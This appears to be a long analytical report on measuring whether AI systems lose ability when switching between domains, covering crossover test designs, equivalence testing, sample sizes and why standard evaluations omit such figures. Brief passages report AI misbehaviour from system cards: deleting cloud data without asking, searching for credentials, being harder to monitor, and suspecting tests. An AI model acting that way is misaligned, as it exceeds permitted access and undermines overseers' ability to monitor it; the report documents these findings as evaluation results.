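So and colleagues illustrate the failure to generalise with the law system, which scores 63.5% in law and averages 55.8% in the other five domains. I think this example is mistaken, because the tests differ in difficulty. The fair comparison is between the law system and the system optimised for each of the other domains. Those five specialists average 56.3% in their own domains, only half a point more than the law system, which beat the specialists in science and mathematics.

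A real failure in the table is the common-sense system's score of 0.6% in law. That system had been optimised on true-or-false questions, and it kept giving true-or-false answers when a test needed something else. The score is weak evidence of what the underlying model knows about law, since the same model scores above 60% with other roles and connections. Optimising for all six domains together avoided such collapses.

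So and colleagues also looked at how the agents worked together. When they moved the law system to science, a "Legal Text Extractor" tried to do physics calculations, and other agents ignored the messages they received. The final answer could still be right because a single copy of the model could solve the problem alone. The study's measure of how well agents kept to their roles fell to 22% of its value in law.

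That measure somewhat exaggerates the breakdown. It rises when an agent's output resembles its role description, and even a correct physics answer will not resemble a description of legal work. Still, the examples show that a good score in a new domain can come from the model rather than from how the agents are organized. If a developer claims that the teamwork is general, a fair test would include one copy of the model working alone.

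### When the provider changes the model

The researchers in these studies knew when a system had changed, but a provider's customers may not. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in 2023, and part of the decline they measured was only a change of format. Their comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but their method depended on customers being able to choose between dated versions of OpenAI's model, and that choice still matters.

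A dated model name is meant to keep referring to the same version, whereas a general name can switch to a newer one. An evaluator who tests under the general name may therefore publish a score for a model that customers no longer get. Such an update may explain why the results of the GPT-4o experiment reversed between May and June 2026, though only OpenAI could confirm this.

Release notes help, but they don't cover losses in domains that the provider didn't retest. Providers eventually retire dated versions, and outsiders can then no longer repeat tests on them. Even a fixed model can behave differently if the provider or the customer changes its harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

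### What an evaluator has to record

A line such as "GPT-4, law, 85%" doesn't identify a system well enough for anyone to check the result later. The record needs:

1. The exact version name, the date of the test and whether the name can move to another version. For a model with public weights, a digital fingerprint of the weights file settles its identity.
2. The harness and the reasoning effort. For a team of agents, this includes their roles and connections.
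3. Every question, the full answer and the mark. If a score falls after an update, someone can then see whether the model got the law wrong or only put the answer in an unexpected place.
4. A second run of the unchanged system, so that ordinary variation doesn't pass for forgetting.
5. Any known training since the previous test, with scores before and after it in domains that the training did not target.

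With this record, a later evaluator can tell whether a new score belongs to the same system. If the version has changed, the 85% applies only to the old version, and the new version needs to be tested in algebra and history as well as law.

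## How could one test whether ability survives a change of domain?

A company that wants to show its system can replace an employee needs evidence that hours of one kind of work don't make the system worse at another. Existing studies each measured part of this, usually with short histories or few domains, and nobody appears to have published a complete test. The fullest proposal, by Reynolds (October 2025), describes how to add stability to the ten-domain score. It provides formulas, protocols and predictions, but it measures no system and all of its example data are illustrative. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)*, a later framework by Doleh and Chinnam (2026), lists memory and transfer between domains among nine things to measure, but also leaves the measuring to future work.

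### Weights by centrality

Reynolds wants central abilities to count for more, and distinguishes three ways for an ability to be central. Other abilities may depend on it, damage to it may lower scores elsewhere, or strengthening it may make the whole system more stable. To measure the last two, someone has to weaken or strengthen one ability and retest the rest. That would be unethical with people and is difficult with a commercial model, so Reynolds starts from human test data:

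$$w_i = \lambda\, g_i + (1-\lambda)\, s_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of domain $i$, $g_i$ is how closely the domain tracks the general factor in people, and $s_i$ is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on the domain. Both $g_i$ and $s_i$ are shares that add up to 1. Reynolds varies $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.9 and reports the resulting range of scores to show how much the choice of $\lambda$ matters.

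The paper's example weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for general knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for visual and auditory processing, 7% each for long-term storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

These weights worsen the memory problem that Reynolds himself raises. Storage counts for 10% under equal weights but only 7% here, so a system with no long-term memory could reach 93% instead of 90%. GPT-5, which scored zero for storage, would rise from 57% to 64%. Human data are a poor guide to how much storage should count because almost everyone can form memories.

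### Three indices of stability

The profile index measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A tester scores all ten domains, disturbs the system in some way, and scores them again. For each disturbance $j$, $r_j$ is the correlation between the two profiles. Reynolds averages the correlations over $n$ disturbances with Fisher's transformation, a standard method that stretches the scale near 1 before averaging:

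$$\bar{r} = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \operatorname{arctanh}(r_j)\right), \qquad \text{profile index} = \frac{1+\bar{r}}{2}$$

An index of 1 means the pattern survived, 0.5 means the new pattern has no relation to the old one, and 0 means the strengths and weaknesses have swapped places. Reynolds suggests treating 0.85 or more as robust.

A correlation does not reflect the overall level of scores, so Reynolds adds a measure of level. It divides the average score under each disturbance by the average baseline score, caps each ratio at 1, and averages the ratios. If a system's average falls from 69.5 to 39.5, the level measure is 0.57.

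The disturbances come from three families:

- Delays of 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days, with a clean session each time.
- Loss of support, such as cutting the input to a tenth of its maximum length or turning off document search.
- Changes to the questions, such as new wording, missing information, or a task that applies mathematical reasoning to literature.

The evaluator publishes the families of disturbances in advance but draws the specific ones at random, then releases the random seeds so that others can check the draw. Developers know what kinds of disturbance to expect but can't train for the exact test. The same method would work equally well for choosing which domains follow one another. But none of the families includes Birch's situation, in which hours of mathematics come before ordinary law questions. A test of domain transitions would need to add it.

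The second index, for durable learning, measures how well a system retains what it has learned. The tester teaches it something, then tests it immediately and again in clean sessions after one, three and seven days. The index is the average of the later scores divided by the immediate score, again capped at 1. Suppose a system answers 60% of the questions on a topic before the lesson, 90% just after it and 60% at every later test. It has forgotten the whole lesson, yet the index is 0.67. Subtracting the score before the lesson from both the immediate and later scores would lower the index to 0.

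The index for error decay measures whether a system corrects itself. It gets up to five attempts at a task, with brief feedback such as "incorrect, try again". The index is

$$\frac{e_1 - e_K}{e_1} \times (1 - B)$$

where $e_1$ and $e_K$ are the error rates on the first and last attempts, and $B$ is the share of all movement in the error rate that went the wrong way. If the error rate goes from 80% to 40%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the net improvement is 0.75. The rate moved 100 points in total, 20 of them upwards, so $B$ is 0.2 and the index is 0.6.

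The tasks for this index can't be multiple-choice, because a system could get a perfect score for self-correction without understanding any of the questions. On questions with four options, a system that guesses at random and never repeats a wrong answer has error rates of 75%, 50%, 25% and zero over four attempts.

Reynolds combines the three indices with a geometric mean, replacing any zero with one millionth. A system that retains nothing between sessions and scores zero for durable learning can get at most 0.01 overall, even if changing domains never affects its performance. This makes the combined index unsuitable for studying domain transitions.

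### Tools that extend an ability and tools that replace it

Reynolds also proposes a test for whether a tool extends an ability the system already has or replaces one it lacks. The tester scores the system with all its tools, then with damaged tools (for example, with 30% of a document database missing), and then with no tools.

In one of the paper's examples, a system's retrieval score goes from 80% to 70% to 65%. Its database helps, but most of the ability remains without it. Another system goes from 80% to 45% to 20%, so its first score mostly came from text in its input. Under Reynolds's rule, a tool extends an ability if each step lowers the score by less than 20 points and the profile keeps its shape. The tool replaces the ability if the first step lowers the score by more than 30 points or if removing the tool causes a near-total collapse. Losses between 20 and 30 points are inconclusive.

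The three-way comparison is useful, but the labels are questionable. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that didn't preserve its hidden reasoning, which would count as replacement under this rule. Many people would also lose more than 30 points on a long-division test without a pencil, but that wouldn't mean the pencil does the arithmetic for them. The size of the loss shows how much a system depends on a support. How much that dependence matters is determined by how likely the support is to fail in use, so a tester should report all three scores and a claimant should specify which one the claim relies on.

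### Where the profile index fails

The level measure detects uniform falls, which leave the correlation at 1. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* notes that, for personality profiles, the correlation treats two profiles as identical whenever one is a linear function of the other.

But a correlation of 1 also breaks the average, because arctanh(1) is infinite. Suppose a system's profile falls uniformly under one disturbance and is rearranged at random under two others, giving correlations of 1, 0 and 0. The average of the transformed values is then infinite, so the index is 1. Measurement noise would usually keep a real correlation just below 1, but this hardly helps. Correlations of 0.999, 0 and 0 give an index of 0.93, which is comfortably "robust", even though the profile was rearranged at random under two of the three disturbances.

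The index also fails for the most general kind of system, one that is equally good at everything. A correlation compares how scores vary around their average, and a flat profile has no variation, so the formula divides zero by zero. In practice, a system with a true score of 90% in every domain would get slightly different measured scores each time, but those differences would be noise, unrelated from one test to the next. The expected correlation would therefore be about zero and the index about 0.5, which Reynolds interprets as halfway to random reorganisation.

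A drop in a single score is a more ordinary failure, and it matters most for domain transitions. Reynolds's example profile has scores from 45 to 90, including 75 for reading and writing. If only that score fell, to 50, the profile index would be 0.93 and the level measure 0.96. Birch's loss in law was also 25 points, and a loss of that size would count as minor on both measures.

Distance measures avoid some of these problems. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* describes indices by Cronbach and Gleser, the simplest of which adds up the squared changes. A fall of 30 points in all ten domains gives 9,000, and an unchanged flat profile correctly gives zero. Subtracting each profile's average first removes the change in level, which reduces the 9,000 to zero and leaves only changes in the pattern. *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*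 suggests using very different measures together to see whether they agree. For ten domains, though, printing the ten changes is clearest, because it shows which ability fell and by how much.

### A transition experiment

The following experiment combines methods from medical trials, statistics and existing tests of language models. Nobody appears to have run all of it.

The basic structure comes from the crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments. In the simplest version, researchers randomly assign some patients to take treatment A and then B, and the others B and then A. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that each patient serves as their own control, so a crossover trial can match the precision of an ordinary trial while using half as many participants or fewer. The main danger is carryover, where the first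 treatment still has an effect during the second period. Medical researchers often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout, to let the effect fade.

A test of a language model should measure carryover, with a fresh session serving as the washout. Unlike a patient, a model can answer the same question in every condition without remembering it, provided that the tester turns off any memory between sessions.

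1. Fix the system. The model version, harness, reasoning effort and marking rules stay the same throughout. Marking can matter more than the effect under study. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answers and moved its score on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6%. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about three points between servers. All conditions should therefore run on the same servers over the same days, in random order.

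2. Choose the questions. They should be new and difficult enough for a fresh score of about 80%, which leaves room for a fall or a rise. The tester groups them into blocks of 20 and shuffles the order within each block.

3. Give each block in four conditions. What comes before the block changes, but the questions don't.

4. Match the earlier work. It should take up the same amount of input in every condition except the fresh one. The system does the work itself, and the tester never marks it or suggests answers. Supplied answers, like those that Gupta and colleagues put in the history, would double as worked examples. The neutral text should be varied, unlike Tanner's repeated filler.

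5. Balance the order. Mathematics comes before law as often as law comes before mathematics.

6. Return to the first domain at the end of the session.

Here are invented results for law:

| Before the law questions | Law score | Change from fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | |
| Neutral text | 83 | −2 |
| Other law work | 82 | −3 |
| Mathematics | 74 | −11 |

The transition effect is −11 points. Neutral text of the same length lowered the score by two points, so two of the eleven would probably have been lost anyway. The law score is also eight points lower after mathematics than after an equal amount of law, so the length of the session can't explain most of the loss.

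Returning to the first domain shows whether the system recovers. If a session goes from algebra to law and back to algebra, the tester compares the final algebra score with the score at the same point in an all-algebra session, because a comparison with the opening algebra score would mix recovery with the effects of session length. Scores by position within each block of questions also show how long a drop lasts. A model that does badly on the first two law questions and then recovers has a much smaller problem than one that does badly on all 20.

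A tester also needs to vary the length of the earlier work. Ability may be unaffected after six exchanges but much reduced after six hours, and the loss may not grow smoothly. Kaplan's reasoning model looked unchanged after training on advice that was three-quarters harmful, but became about nine points less aligned when the harmful share reached 90%. Testing only one length could miss a similar threshold.

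With more than two domains, one long session can test several transitions. These four sessions cover every ordered pair of four domains exactly once:

| Session | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Law | Programming | Medicine |
| 2 | Law | Medicine | Algebra | Programming |
| 3 | Medicine | Programming | Law | Algebra |
| 4 | Programming | Algebra | Medicine | Law |

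Each domain also appears once in every position. The same kind of arrangement covers ten domains in ten sessions, which the tester repeats with different questions. It suits the claim that a system can do any job, in any order, and do the tenth as well as the first. But a low score in the fourth position could come from any of the three earlier domains, so any suspected pair of domains needs a separate test.

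Two checks show whether the test itself works. The first is to run the fresh condition twice to measure the noise. The second is a positive control, in which the tester deliberately causes a loss, for instance by lowering the reasoning effort, to check that the test can detect it. Without this control, a finding of no loss could mean that the test was too weak. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) used two deliberately damaged configurations and registered the expected losses in advance. The test detected both losses in the right order, although they were about twice as large as predicted.

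### How many questions it takes

Suppose a system scores 80% when fresh and the tester wants to notice a fall to 77%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions, which simplifies to

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; V}{d^2}$$

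where $d$ is the fall to detect (0.03), 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards, and $V$ is the variance of the difference between two answers.

If the tester uses different questions in the two conditions, $V$ is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.337, and the test needs about 2,940 questions per condition.

If the tester asks the same questions both times, most get the same mark and add nothing to the variance. Suppose 10% of the marks change, with 6.5% of answers going from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. $V$ is then about 0.10, and 870 questions are enough. Asking the same questions cuts the work by about 70%. The reduction is this large only if few marks change, so the tester has to do a trial run to estimate how many will change.

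These numbers assume that each question is independent evidence, but 20 law questions that follow the same stretch of mathematics can all be affected by whatever went wrong in it. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. If the changes in score within a session have a correlation of 0.05, using blocks of 20 nearly doubles the number of questions needed, from 870 to about 1,700. Running more sessions with fewer questions in each would reduce that number, but every session needs its own stretch of mathematics first, which may account for most of the test's cost.

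When good questions are scarce, the tester can ask each one several times and average the scores. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

Small tests can't detect small drops in performance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, points out that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Kaplan used 30 questions, each in six wordings. For a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, the smallest detectable change was about three points. For models that gave it 85% or 63% of the time, it was about 6.5 to 11 points.

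Testing many pairs of domains also produces false alarms. Ten domains have 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. If no pair has any real effect, a 5% false-alarm rate still produces about 4.5 alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is about 99% if the pairs are independent. With 870 questions per pair, the worst of the 90 would typically show a fall of about 2.6 points from noise alone, which a critic could publish as proof of drift.

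The remedy is to treat the first round as a search and then retest the worst pairs with new questions. Kaplan did something similar. One of the two tendencies that clearly shifted had fallen by about 18 points in the preliminary run, and it fell by 12 with newly written questions. The effect was real, but selecting it for its size had probably exaggerated the first estimate.

The full search would take 78,300 answers after a change of domain (90 × 870), not counting the fresh runs and other controls. If every answer needed its own three hours of earlier work, that work would take 234,900 hours. Blocks of 20 reduce this to under 12,000 hours, or about 23,000 after allowing for the clustering. An evaluator with a smaller budget could draw pairs at random, as Reynolds does with disturbances, or test the transitions common in a particular job.

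### Why finding no loss isn't enough

Suppose a company tests the move from mathematics to law with 100 questions. The score falls from 80% to 77%, and the mark changes on 10% of the questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about three. The company announces that the system retains its ability because the fall isn't statistically significant, even though the result is compatible with a loss of nine points. If a system passes whenever the fall isn't significant, a company can improve its chance of passing by asking fewer questions.

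A claim that ability survives needs an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any change is small. The tester first sets an equivalence margin, the largest change that still counts as no change. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. One checks whether a loss as large as the margin can be ruled out, and the other does the same for a gain. If both can be ruled out, the tester concludes that the change lies within the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside the margin. In the example with 100 questions, the 90% interval runs from about −8 to +2, so the result doesn't support the claim if the margin is three points. A small test gives a wide interval, which makes it harder for a company to support the claim.

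A difference in performance between domains can be statistically detectable and still fall within the margin that an equivalence test allows. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models did equally well in both languages, with a margin of ten points. It detected differences of up to 4.8 points for four models, but all 12 models that scored above the floor passed the equivalence test. A margin of three points could have reversed some of those verdicts. Testers therefore need to publish the margin before anyone sees the results, and give a reason for it. People lose two or three points of accuracy in simple task-switching experiments, so three points is a defensible placeholder until someone measures skilled workers on the same sequence of tasks.

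Singh provides tables of how many questions an equivalence test needs. For a margin of three points with 10% of marks changing, the formula behind the tables gives about 690. Singh intends this to give an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference, but the actual chance is about 60%, because the test must rule out both a gain and a loss larger than the margin. An 80% chance requires about 950 questions. About 690 is enough for a tester who wants to rule out only a loss, which is a reasonable choice here because few customers would object to algebra improving their system's legal work.

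A small true loss makes the test much harder to pass. If the true loss is one point, the system is only two points from the three-point margin, and the test needs about 1,550 questions instead of 950. A system that loses exactly three points should fail no matter how many questions it answers.

A claim about every pair is harder still to support. If each of 90 pairs has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, even a perfectly stable system would almost never pass them all (0.8 to the 90th power is about two in a billion). To give such a system an 80% chance of passing all 90, the tester would need about 2,420 questions per pair, again before allowing for clusters. Readers could easily confuse "no detectable drift in 90 pairs", which takes little testing to claim, with "no pair loses more than three points", which takes far more.

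### A sample report

Suppose an evaluator tests an invented system called Elm in four domains and publishes a three-point margin in advance. Elm works for two hours before each change of domain. Every condition has 2,000 questions per domain, split into 100 sessions of 20. After allowing for the shared sessions, the standard error of each change in score is about one point.

The report begins with the capability profile and the two controls:

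| Domain | Fresh | After neutral text | After more of the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 88 | 87 | 88 |
| Law | 85 | 84 | 83 |
| Medicine | 82 | 82 | 81 |
| Programming | 79 | 78 | 79 |

The transition table shows how each score changed from its fresh level:

| Earlier work | Algebra | Law | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | | −9 | −1 | +1 |
| Law | −1 | | −2 | 0 |
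| Medicine | 0 | −1 | | −1 |
| Programming | +1 | −4 | 0 | |

The 90% interval extends about 1.6 points on either side of each figure, so nine of the 12 changes pass the equivalence test. Algebra before law clearly fails, with an interval from −10.6 to −7.4. Law before medicine and programming before law are undecided because their intervals cross the margin.

The rest of the report covers the worst pair, recovery and the checks:

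| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst pair, first round | Algebra before law, −9 |
| Worst pair, new questions | −7 (95% interval −9 to −5) |
| Law score by position after algebra | 72 on the first five questions, 81 on the last five |
| Return to algebra after law | 87, against 88 at the same point in an all-algebra session |
| Two fresh runs compared | 0.4 points apart |
| Positive control | Expected a loss of 5, found a loss of 6 |

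The evaluator also needs to publish how many individual marks changed in each direction. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them. In 145 of these, the two versions had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical trials, recommends reporting the number and length of the periods (here, the work blocks), the sequences (the orders of domains), the unit of randomisation (the session) and any washout (the use of fresh sessions).

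Elm's developer could truthfully claim that the system keeps its ability in algebra and programming after two hours of work in any of the other three domains, but not that it keeps its ability in all four. The average of the 12 changes is only −1.4, well inside the margin, so reporting only the average would hide the seven-point loss in law.

A law firm that also writes software can ignore the algebra result, but it would want to know whether the four-point loss after programming exceeds the margin. If the true loss is four points, showing this would take about 12,000 questions, because the loss is only one point above the margin. The firm would probably do better to open a fresh session before each contract.

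## Why does no standard evaluation report these changes?

A report like Elm's would show a law firm how much a system's legal work changes after two hours of algebra. No widely used evaluation appears to publish such a figure, although some test long conversations and many compare one model with the next.

### What the published evaluations report

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major model, a document about its safety and abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mostly about safety. Outside the companies, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that averages nine evaluations, and Epoch AI fits scores from many benchmarks to one scale. The nonprofit METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. MMLU's exam questions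 cover 57 subjects.

| Evaluation | Does each task start fresh? | Are domains mixed? | Are there retests or order effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra card | Often, but some tests start from an existing conversation or simulate a long one | Separate tests for each topic | Compares models, not orders of work |
| Anthropic's system cards | Mostly, apart from long-context and multi-turn tests | Separate benchmarks | Compares models, not orders of work |
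| Artificial Analysis index | Yes | Only in the average of four categories | One to five runs per task, no change of order |
| Epoch index | Depends on the benchmarks it uses | Only in the calculation | No |
| METR time horizons | Yes | Mostly software-related work | Repeated runs, no change of order |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Each game does, but its levels follow one another | One kind of game | Every player gets the levels in the same order |
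| MMLU | Yes | 57 subjects, one question at a time | No |

MMLU's usual setup puts five solved examples before each question, all from the same subject as that question.

AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, comes closer to a working week. Its 91 tasks are spread across four business projects, each running over several simulated weeks with a stream of emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. An employee would carry the first week's work into the second, but the models complete each task in an independent run, without their earlier submissions. Some later tasks come with the same reference files for every model, so a model that did the first week's work badly can start the second with files that don't contain its mistakes.

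### The nearest exceptions

Long-context tests check whether a model can still find or use what matters in a large amount of text. They sometimes reveal drift between versions. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering but worse at retrieving several facts from a long input, a loss that Anthropic published. But these tests vary only how much the model has to read, so they don't measure how the kind of work it has just done affects its performance.

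Multi-turn tests have existed for some time. OpenAI, for example, simulates long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. The simulated user reacts to the model, so problems can build up as they would in real use. However, the published score covers the whole conversation, there is no score from a fresh session to compare it with, and the subject of the conversation changes little.

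Researchers who study continual learning retest old domains after each stage of training, but they mostly work with small open models. Standard reports on commercial models don't include such results.

Lassiter and Bent list several measures of robustness that could capture these changes with small modifications. For prompt robustness, a tester divides a system's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. The same calculation could compare a system's law score after it has worked on mathematics with its law score without that earlier work. If the score fell from 85 to 74, the result would be 0.87. But the cap would hide any improvement, and they don't list earlier work in another domain among the disturbances to test, which include failing tools, rearranged data and deliberate attacks.

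The closest exception is in OpenAI's card. To predict how Astra would behave at work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. It counted 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI could use the same setup to measure transition effects by adding a law question to each history and comparing the answer with one given in a fresh session.

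The replays aren't perfect. A judge model that compared Astra's replayed turns with the originals mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, against 0.76% in the original traffic. Neither problem would matter much for an algebra or law question, unless the model tries harder when it suspects a test.

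### Why testers keep questions apart

The best-documented reason is that testers want each question to be a separate piece of evidence. Artificial Analysis provides the reference files in AA-Briefcase so that each task can run on its own. Every model then faces the same inputs, and an early mistake doesn't affect later scores. Testers can retry a task after a technical failure, which Artificial Analysis does up to 30 times, whereas a failure in the third hour of a long session would mean starting again. Independent questions also make the statistics simpler. However, this design removes any effect of one task on the next.

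The lack of an agreed list of domains is a weaker explanation, because a tester can measure what changes when a system moves from mathematics to law without settling what the other domains are. Existing evaluations do choose different domains. Artificial Analysis divides its index equally among knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 11 domains where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* covers finance, software, cybersecurity and healthcare, among others. Although this disagreement prevents a standard table that every company fills in, anyone could still publish a first one.

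Cost is a bigger obstacle for independent testers, because the number of ordered pairs grows with the square of the number of domains. The four categories in the Artificial Analysis index make 12 pairs, the 11 domains of GDPx make 110, and MMLU's 57 subjects make 3,192. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that running Claude Fable 5.1 on the index costs $12.99 per task. At that rate, 870 questions for each of 12 pairs would cost about $136,000, excluding the cost of the earlier work.

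A large developer has the resources to do this. In its replays, OpenAI generated 108,436 final turns for the two models, more than the 78,300 answers that a search of 90 pairs would need after a change of domain. The histories already existed, so OpenAI did not have to generate the earlier work. It used the replays to measure misbehaviour, which is a defensible priority for a model that can break into well-protected computer systems.

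Differences in memory and harness, which greatly changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, make comparisons between companies harder. After three hours of mathematics, one product may keep the whole history while another has replaced it with a summary. A transition test would then compare the summarising software as much as the models. Safeguards can differ too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations, and only Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A change from chemistry to biology could therefore lower Fable's score without any loss of ability. These differences are good reasons to be careful with rankings, but a company can still test its own product with the memory its customers get.

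Buyers and journalists also like a single number, but this explains the headlines better than it explains the missing data, because a headline score can be published with a detailed table. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* leads with Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which it says both Anthropic and Google cite. In Science News' early 2025 article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, José Hernández-Orallo complained that many developers give one accuracy figure per benchmark and don't show which types of question the model got wrong. Artificial Analysis, however, does publish scores for its separate evaluations, and Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, adds a profile of the four categories next to the total in his gallery of models.

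Developers have a commercial motive not to report these changes, since competitors could use a published seven-point loss in law in their advertising. Yet developers do publish some weaknesses. Anthropic reported the fall in retrieval, and OpenAI reported in its card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and that monitors flagged it more often for searching for credentials. The motive also can't explain why Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which don't sell the models, publish no transition scores either. It probably affects what companies choose to measure more than what they publish. OpenAI claims on its launch page that Astra "answers side questions without dropping the broader task". A transition test could check this, because it is a claim about recovering from a change of subject.

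The habit of isolating questions seems the most important of these reasons, because developers and independent testers share it. Independent testers can't afford to change it, and a developer who could afford to has little to gain.

### When the yardstick changes

Repeating an evaluation may not reveal drift, because the evaluation may have changed in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch. Four days later the firm moved to a new version, and its *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026) gave Astra 53. By October, Tom's Hardware reported a score of 57 on version 5. Changes in the index are a far more likely cause of these differences than changes to the model, but someone who saw only the scores could mistake them for drift.

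Testers have good reasons to revise their tests. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* explains that leading models had become too good for the old tests to separate them, so the firm made version 4.0 harder and top scores fell to 50 or below. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three evaluations, removed one and changed the weights. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its tests and updated another test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. If an update from Meta had made the model 2.7 points worse that week, its score would have stayed the same.

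Revising an evaluation doesn't change every model's score equally. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3, but on version 5 Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49. A conversion based on Astra's change would add four points to the old scores and predict 57 for Fable 5.1, which is eight points too high. The new tests presumably suited Astra better, and no single formula for converting totals can account for that.

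In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected how it calculates horizons from the results but left the tasks unchanged. The correction cut recent models' values by up to 20%, enough to reduce a five-hour horizon to four. If a developer then updates the model and its true horizon rises from 4 hours to 4.8, anyone who compares the new figure with the uncorrected one will see a fall from 5 to 4.8, even though the model has improved by a fifth.

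System cards have the same problem, because both the tests and the models can change between cards. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It reruns older models for each new card, which makes the comparison within one card fair, but it may run later versions of those models than the ones it launched. So when a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in a later card differs from the one in Sol's own card, the test, the model or both may have changed. OpenAI is well placed to tell which changed, since it has both versions.

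Mistakes also add to the confusion. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described a grading change that wasn't yet in the runs behind the published scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a change log that records even a correction from 70.7% to 70.6%. Such logs are useful because they show readers that the model didn't cause the change in score.

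The surest way to separate a change in the test from a change in the system is to run the old system on the new test. Here is an invented example of a model that its provider updated in March, shortly after the tester revised the test:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| January version of the model | 60 | 46 |
| March version of the model | not run | 42 |

The published scores would be 60 and then 42, a fall of 18 points. Readers could not tell how much of that fall came from the update without the January version's score on the new test, which is 46. The change of test accounts for 14 points and the update for only four.

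If the provider has retired the old version, a tester can instead use linking items, which are questions that stay in the test, with the same marking rules, when the rest of it changes. A lower score on them can't come from changes to the test. With two hundred linking items, a tester could reliably detect a fall of about six points if the update changes 10% of the marks. The tester has to keep the items private to avoid contamination.

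When only the grader has changed, the tester can measure its effect on the scores by running the new grader on the saved answers, without needing the old model.

Retired tests can also help detect declines. A test on which every leading model scores 98% can't measure progress, but it can still show a fall to 90%. OpenAI already keeps jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) from earlier rounds of testing and checks that each new model resists them. Developers could run similar checks on algebra and contract law.

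### Does the gap matter?

One argument against the need to report transition effects is that they may be small in current models. The available results suggest this, since GPT-5 lost at most a few points on average after a short change of task. If every leading model loses about two points, a ranking based on fresh sessions will still be right. David Rein of METR told Science News that benchmarks can be reasonable for comparing models even though they reveal little about real-world ability. Many buyers need only that comparison, and a user who notices a problem can open a new session.

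A related argument is that scores on long tasks already reflect the losses. In AA-Briefcase, a model may take up to 500 turns to read documents, write code and prepare a report. If switching between these kinds of work made the model's report worse, its score would fall. An employer who only wants to know whether the work gets done doesn't need a separate figure for drift.

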